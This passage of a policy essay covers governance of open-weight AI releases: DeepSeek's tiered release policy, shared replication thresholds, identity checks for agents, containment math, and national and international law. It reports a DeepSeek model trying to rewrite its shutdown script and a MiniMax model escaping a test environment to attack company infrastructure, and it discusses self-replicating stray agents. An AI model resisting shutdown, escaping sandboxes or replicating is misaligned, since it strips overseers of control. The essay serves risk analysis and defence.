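DeepSeek adopted its own tiers on December 3, 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company now approves the release of model weights separately from its online service. It rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

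| Tier | Ability in a given area | What publication requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Comparison with "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

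According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026), the policy's definition of loss of control includes self-replication and resisting changes to a model's goals, so it covers the ability that would matter most in a launched agent. Testers check both whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it is inclined to use it.

Before it publishes any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters used in its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. About a week before this policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

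The weakest part of the policy is its bottom tier. If a bolder company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model may fall from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. DeepSeek could reply that a slightly weaker model adds little once the stronger one is available, much as OpenAI reasoned for gpt-oss, but the most optimistic developer would then be deciding how cautious DeepSeek has to be.

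The committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek relies on the committee's judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. Liu doubts that companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests, and an outsider would find it hard to tell if DeepSeek had broken its promise.

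MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some abilities in the public, open-weight version of its new M4 model and will offer them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the model could escape a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. Users can undo ordinary safety training in downloadable weights, so whether the restriction works depends on how MiniMax implemented it.

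### A threshold that developers share

Developers could also agree on one thing that none of them will do, such as publishing a model capable of autonomous replication. This would replace part of a value judgement with a question they can settle by testing. Honest developers who disagree about whether open weights do more good than harm could still agree on whether a model copied itself to eight new machines.

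Some common wording already exists. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published together. But using the same definitions does not commit companies to each other to obey them, and each company still judges its own models.

An agreement also has to include nearly everyone. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing a capable enough model. If eight join and keep their word, the chance that at least one of the other two publishes is 19%. If nine join, it is still 10%. The real figures would probably be higher, because the developers most willing to publish are the least likely to join.

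The threshold would have to be set below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because people can draw new abilities out of a model long after it is published, as they did with Llama 3.1. A model that can replicate only with occasional human help might therefore already be too capable to publish. Developers will be hard to persuade of this, because customers want many of the skills involved, such as setting up software on an unfamiliar computer.

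### Checks on servers, payments and agents

Once someone has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor an agreement among developers can stop them from launching an agent. But an agent that covers its own costs needs somewhere to run, a means of payment and usually some accounts. The companies that supply these could require the name of the person responsible for the agent.

An identity check might deter a reckless actor, who could otherwise expect to escape any penalty. It also gives investigators someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. Banks already check their customers' identities, but anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification. Automaton and Spore.fun both relied on such wallets. Checks at cryptocurrency exchanges would identify people who convert an agent's earnings into ordinary money, but would miss an agent that spends its earnings directly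 on more computing.

Hosting companies face a version of the curse too. Suppose ten companies each recognise and refuse a stray agent 90% of the time. An agent that applies to all ten has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one. The least careful company therefore determines whether the agent gets hosted, and it may earn good money from customers the others turn away. Identity checks work best if the law requires them of every company, or if the companies share the names of customers they have refused.

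An agent could also carry an identifier, a digital credential that links it to a responsible person and that the issuer can revoke. In October 2025 Visa introduced a similar scheme for shopping agents, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops recognise approved agents by a digital signature. Someone who wants an unaccountable agent will not register it, and the agent can pretend to be a person. An identifier is useful only where services refuse agents that lack one. Such refusals would make it harder for an unregistered agent to earn the money it needs to keep running, but would somewhat reduce the privacy of people with harmless agents.

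None of these checks applies to an agent that runs on its owner's computer, or to one that steals computing power from devices such as hijacked TV boxes.

### Finding and stopping stray agents

Defenders don't have to prevent every launch if they can stop an agent from spreading. Recall that R is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it stops running. If defenders block a share b of those new copies, R falls to R(1 − b). The outbreak dies out when this is below 1, so they need

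b > 1 − 1/R.

At R = 1.1, defenders have to block only about 9% of new copies, but at R = 2 they have to block half, and at R = 5 four-fifths. Epidemiologists calculate how many people to vaccinate in the same way. Modest defences could therefore contain the slow replicators that seem most likely to come first, but would fail against much faster ones.

Defenders can lower R by fixing the flaws an agent uses, spotting infected machines sooner, or warning each other which servers an agent relies on. The Stimson Center recommends faster patching and behavioural analysis, which looks for suspicious activity instead of known flaws. Behavioural analysis could help against an agent that devises a new attack for each machine. But the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the American government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

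Unlike the earlier measures, preparation works whether an optimist or a criminal launched the agent or it escaped from a laboratory. It also requires no judgement about who deserves access. Its main weakness is that makers of cheap household devices rarely fix flaws in them. An agent that hides well could also spread a long way before anyone responds.

### What the law covers

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern the companies that develop it. Three American states have passed such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistle-blowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the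 start of 2027. It will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties may make a developer think harder before publishing weights, but their main effect is disclosure, and a developer can still take a risk it has described accurately. The RAISE Act's duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company that gives its best models away may earn less than that.

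Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it goes beyond the state laws mainly by letting the government block a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might cover an agent launched by someone who downloaded and altered the model, depending on whether a court still considered the altered copy the developer's model. If it did, the developer would have a strong reason to worry about what its most optimistic user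 might do.

The European Union's AI Act covers both open and closed models. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk". Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply. Because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing its weights, the code encourages them to build in safeguards beforehand and tell users about the risks.

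| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach publication? | Does it reach a downloader's launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Indirectly, through disclosure | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | Indirectly, through disclosure | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts January 2027 | Indirectly, through disclosure and audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, the government could block it | No |
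| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes, through prior approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, the government could block it | Perhaps, through the developer's liability |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, through duties on developers | Not in general |

A June 2026 executive order set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, this screening is useful only if someone can act on a bad result before publication.

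None of these rules is aimed at the person who runs an agent at home. Laws against hacking and fraud may apply, but only after the agent has done something wrong and the police have found its owner. Governments could make it an offence to launch an agent with no means of stopping it, but enforcing such a law would involve watching what people do on their own computers. It would be easier to justify a narrower law against deliberately launching an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines, though this would overlap with existing law.

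### The curse between nations

Even the strongest of these rules wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights in China. Bostrom and colleagues warned about this curse between nations, in which the most permissive state decides for the rest.

Good national regulators would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose each government decides as accurately as the earlier five-person majority vote, which wrongly approves a publication worth −1 in 3.1% of cases. If governments decide separately about equivalent models, the chance that at least one wrongly approves is 6.1% with two governments and 27% with ten. If two governments agreed that both must approve, the chance of a bad publication would fall to about 0.1%, but they would wrongly block a publication worth +1 in 6.1% of cases. These figures assume that errors are independent and that governments care only about the common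 good. A government that values the influence or trade that open models bring has another reason to approve.

The leading open models are currently Chinese, so the Chinese government's view matters most. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights and must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models win foreign users, and they suit companies that have too few chips to serve everybody themselves. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for "openness" in a July 2026 speech, but also for security and better safeguards against loss of control. Some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests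 could lead it to tighten control.

China has since created a procedure that could restrain releases. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers under the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft distinguishes gated access from publication much as this discussion does. Foreigners can keep using Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces, but running a model that contains restricted technology on foreign servers would fall under the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

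For now, the procedure allows open-weight releases. A ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could in effect export as soon as they filed. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead within six days of the announcement.

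But the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. General-purpose models are getting good at both. If officials read those categories broadly, or withdrew the automatic licences, they could hold back a powerful open model without passing a new law. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits might be meant to protect a national advantage, but they would still reduce the number of people able to launch an agent.

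America's response to Chinese models has done little to reduce the number of people able to act alone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. The purchase bans don't remove copies that people already have, and support for American models may increase the supply of open models.

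In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. An incident channel could limit the effects of a single launch by helping to contain an agent that spread through both countries' machines, but it wouldn't stop companies in either country from publishing model weights.

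A rule on publishing model weights would be easier to check than most arms-control agreements, because publication is a public act. If a Chinese or American company broke the rule, the other government would know within hours, but it would be too late to recall the model. The agreement would therefore depend on tests before release, and each government would have to trust the other's tests or take part in them. That would be difficult because both countries also see AI as a military technology.

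### Whether gatekeeping concentrates power

If only 37 people may use a powerful technology, someone has to choose them. The Stimson Center argues that the response to Mythos has given a few companies and American agencies too much of this power to choose. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos to protect themselves. When it released Fable, it at first downgraded requests it suspected of distillation without telling the user. It apologised and made the downgrades visible only after researchers objected.

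Government control over access could make matters worse. The export controls of June 12 came after a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over military uses of its models, so people could reasonably wonder whether safety was the only motive. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off from American AI at any time. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese models as a result. If those models are open, the controls would increase the number of people who hold capable weights.

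The Stimson Center would rather put money and attention into resilience. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but expects equally capable models to spread anyway. This argument is good for hacking tools, because defenders can fix software and open models help them do it. It is less convincing for an agent that could spread through devices nobody will ever patch. Even a short delay helps if people use it to prepare, so restricting access and building resilience can complement each other.

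The objection does affect which restrictions are justified. Tiered publication and a threshold for replication leave most models open to everyone, while a general rule that kept all strong models closed would give their owners a great deal of power. Restricting access is also less dangerous if whoever controls it publishes the admission criteria, must explain refusals, and lets applicants appeal to someone who doesn't sell the model. Glasswing's members were established companies. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need access just as much, but has much less influence over who gets it.
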